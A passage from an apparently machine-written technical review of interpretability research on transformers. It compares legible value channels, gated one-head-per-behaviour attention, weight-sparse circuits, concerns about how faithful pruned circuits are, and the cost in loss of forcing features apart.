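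This evidence concerns only an informal version of the first grade of isolation, in which some channels have a meaning that a person can recognise. Nobody trained probes to check whether a channel, or the head around it, had dropped other attributes. The paper traces one prediction, "worst" after "It was the best of times, it was the", to named units, but the largest contributions came from MLP units and attention added little. The tracing did not involve changing the units, and Oskin leaves editing them to future work. The other stated limits are a single training run per design, a single model size, and a measure that is undefined for ordinary heads, so the results describe only the altered models.

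### When the penalty kills the detector

In a follow-up, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), Oskin explains why the crispness penalty can backfire. For a channel with mean μ, the average penalty is

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

The penalty is zero for a channel that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, but also for one stuck at either value. In a model that combined Boolean values with similar logical units in its MLP layers, the penalty left only 2 per cent of the MLP units' inputs switch-like. The logical MLP units come from an earlier paper, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026).

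The remedy is a third penalty on any channel whose variance is below 0.003. It raised the share of attention inputs that are switch-like from 20 to 45 per cent and lowered LAMBADA perplexity from 240 to 144. In the final version, which also let each MLP unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary one, that share reached 50 per cent. But only 18 of the 72 heads in the upper half of the network could be read cleanly.

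Because the new penalty uses the same threshold as the test, passing the test is now weaker evidence of legibility. Oskin reports that many channels settle just above the threshold, so the count can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. In the follow-up's interventions, editing single units in deep layers had effects 50 to 184 times more local than editing a conventional model's neurons. Those units are in the MLP, so the result doesn't show whether the model depends on separation within a head's values.

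### One behaviour per head

Readable channels would be of limited use if each behaviour were spread over several heads. In a 2023 online forum post, researchers proposed gated attention blocks as a way to undo this spreading. They started with a one-layer, four-head model trained on five conflicting skip-trigrams like those in Anthropic's toy task. Four of the skip-trigrams each worked from a single head, while the fifth needed all four heads.

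The researchers then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each new head multiplies its attention weights by gates between 0 and 1, which it computes from the hidden states of the two tokens involved. A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair of tokens. If the gates are g_1, g_2 and so on, it is

(g_1^0.6 + g_2^0.6 + …)^(1/0.6)

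One fully open gate costs 1, while two half-open gates cost about 1.59, so training favours using one head.

In the new layer, each rule worked from a single head, and the model still predicted the right token after the researchers removed any or all of the other heads. This causal test shows that different rules run in different heads, but not whether a value vector keeps one attribute of a token and drops another. The gates control where information flows, but the value matrices can still mix attributes.

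The result also describes the replacement layer rather than the original, a limitation it shares with Low-Rank Sparse Attention. The replacement had more heads than there were rules, which made it less necessary for rules to share a head. The method has been tried only on toy data and does not address behaviours spread over several layers.

### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the weights throughout the network. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models, from OpenAI, were trained on Python code, and most had hidden states of 2,048 numbers and attention heads of dimension 16.

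With so few weights, a value channel can read only a handful of the hidden state's coordinates. The other coordinates lie in the kernel of the channel's row of W_V, so nothing the model stores there can reach the channel. The suppression is exact if the model keeps each feature on a few coordinates. Sparse weights encourage this, because reading a feature spread over many coordinates would take many weights.

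In the clearest example, a model closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer detects that the opening mark is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 uses the first property as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second as its value, which determines what it copies. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type through one value channel.

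Gao and colleagues tested whether such circuits were both sufficient and necessary. For each of 20 tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. Removing only those components from the full model severely damaged performance. At equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, whose weights are almost all nonzero.

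In another circuit, a value channel detects opening brackets, and the head averages that channel over the whole text to estimate how deeply a list is nested. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets.

These experiments come closer to the third grade than Oskin's do, because the model's answers depend on particular value channels. The second grade remains mostly untested. Some components, but not all, responded to only one thing across ordinary code, and nobody probed the remaining value channels of the same heads for other attributes.

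### Can pruning invent the separation?

A small circuit is good evidence only if it works the same way as the full model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the finding of smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then showed that the pruning method can mislead.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In the full model, the important head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so it attended equally to every token. It still worked because its value channels were active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the values select the name, when the full model uses attention to do so.

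Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. That circuit used about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real task. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication also set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations, which may give more faithful circuits.

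*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to read, though only for MLP weights. Instead of using circuits, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model describe when each weight matters and checked the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones.

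Some evidence suggests that the sparse models resemble ordinary ones. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability on the bracket task. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its hidden states into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type coordinate and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary. Because they made the change in the hidden state, the experiment does not show that a dense head's value projection isolates the quote type.

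### What does separation cost?

If superposition is useful to a network, preventing it should either make the network worse or require a larger one. The cleanest measurement comes from MLP layers. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and allowed only a few neurons per layer to be active on each token. With eight active neurons, the model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of an ordinary model with 1,024. Descriptions of the sparse model's neurons predicted their activity 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary model.

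*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much making values readable raises a model's loss. Kerce and Fox divided a 516-dimensional stream into six slices and let each head read values from one slice and write to the same one, so that different heads read from exactly perpendicular subspaces. This raised the validation loss from 2.42 to 2.50, or 3.3 per cent. Applying the same restriction to the MLP layers brought the increase to 7.9 per cent.

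These figures probably understate the full increase in loss, because the baseline already kept attention and MLP outputs in separate streams. That change alone raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 in another comparison. But the divided value and output matrices have only a sixth as many weights, so part of the 3.3 per cent may come from having fewer parameters. Kerce and Fox did not test which features each slice held, and a slice of 86 dimensions is large enough to hold many features in superposition.

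All six models with bounded values in every head did worse than the baseline on LAMBADA accuracy, LAMBADA perplexity, a grammar test and a set of school science questions, although Oskin describes them as on a par with it. They share a single baseline run, so an unusually good baseline could explain the pattern. Two models that combined Boolean values with logical MLP units came closer to the baseline, with perplexities of 109.9 and 115.7 after one pass over the data. After a second pass they reached 94.6 and 98.2, but the baseline had improved to 78.1. If that gap is real, short training runs understate the loss in performance.

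One design, with sigmoid values in nine heads per layer and ordinary values in three, failed to train. In some layers, the outputs of the ordinary heads grew to more than 100 times those of the sigmoid heads. Oskin suggests that the ordinary heads had to represent everything the bounded ones couldn't. Boolean heads in the same proportion trained without trouble, so bounded values alone do not explain the failure.

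Weight sparsity requires by far the most compute of any route. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" for being sure that no interference weights remain. Much of the extra compute comes from inefficient training and from hardware that handles scattered zeros badly, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains from superposition. A better clue is that widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, as one would expect if the model had been short of dimensions.

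Restricting where heads attend seems to raise a model's loss much less. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that models with up to 7 billion parameters kept their original loss with about 0.4 per cent of their attention connections. But a head that attends only to "Paris" can still copy information about its country, language and spelling together.

The measured losses in prediction mostly fit the superposition hypothesis, but the methods with small losses still allow superposition in the values. Half of Oskin's channels still lack a clear meaning, and Kerce and Fox's heads can mix features within their slices. These small losses are therefore weak evidence that a model could give up superposition without predicting much worse. To measure how much isolation itself worsens prediction, researchers would have to train ordinary and altered models of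 equal size, measure how well each head's values separate labelled attributes such as country and spelling, and compare the gain in separation with the loss in prediction.
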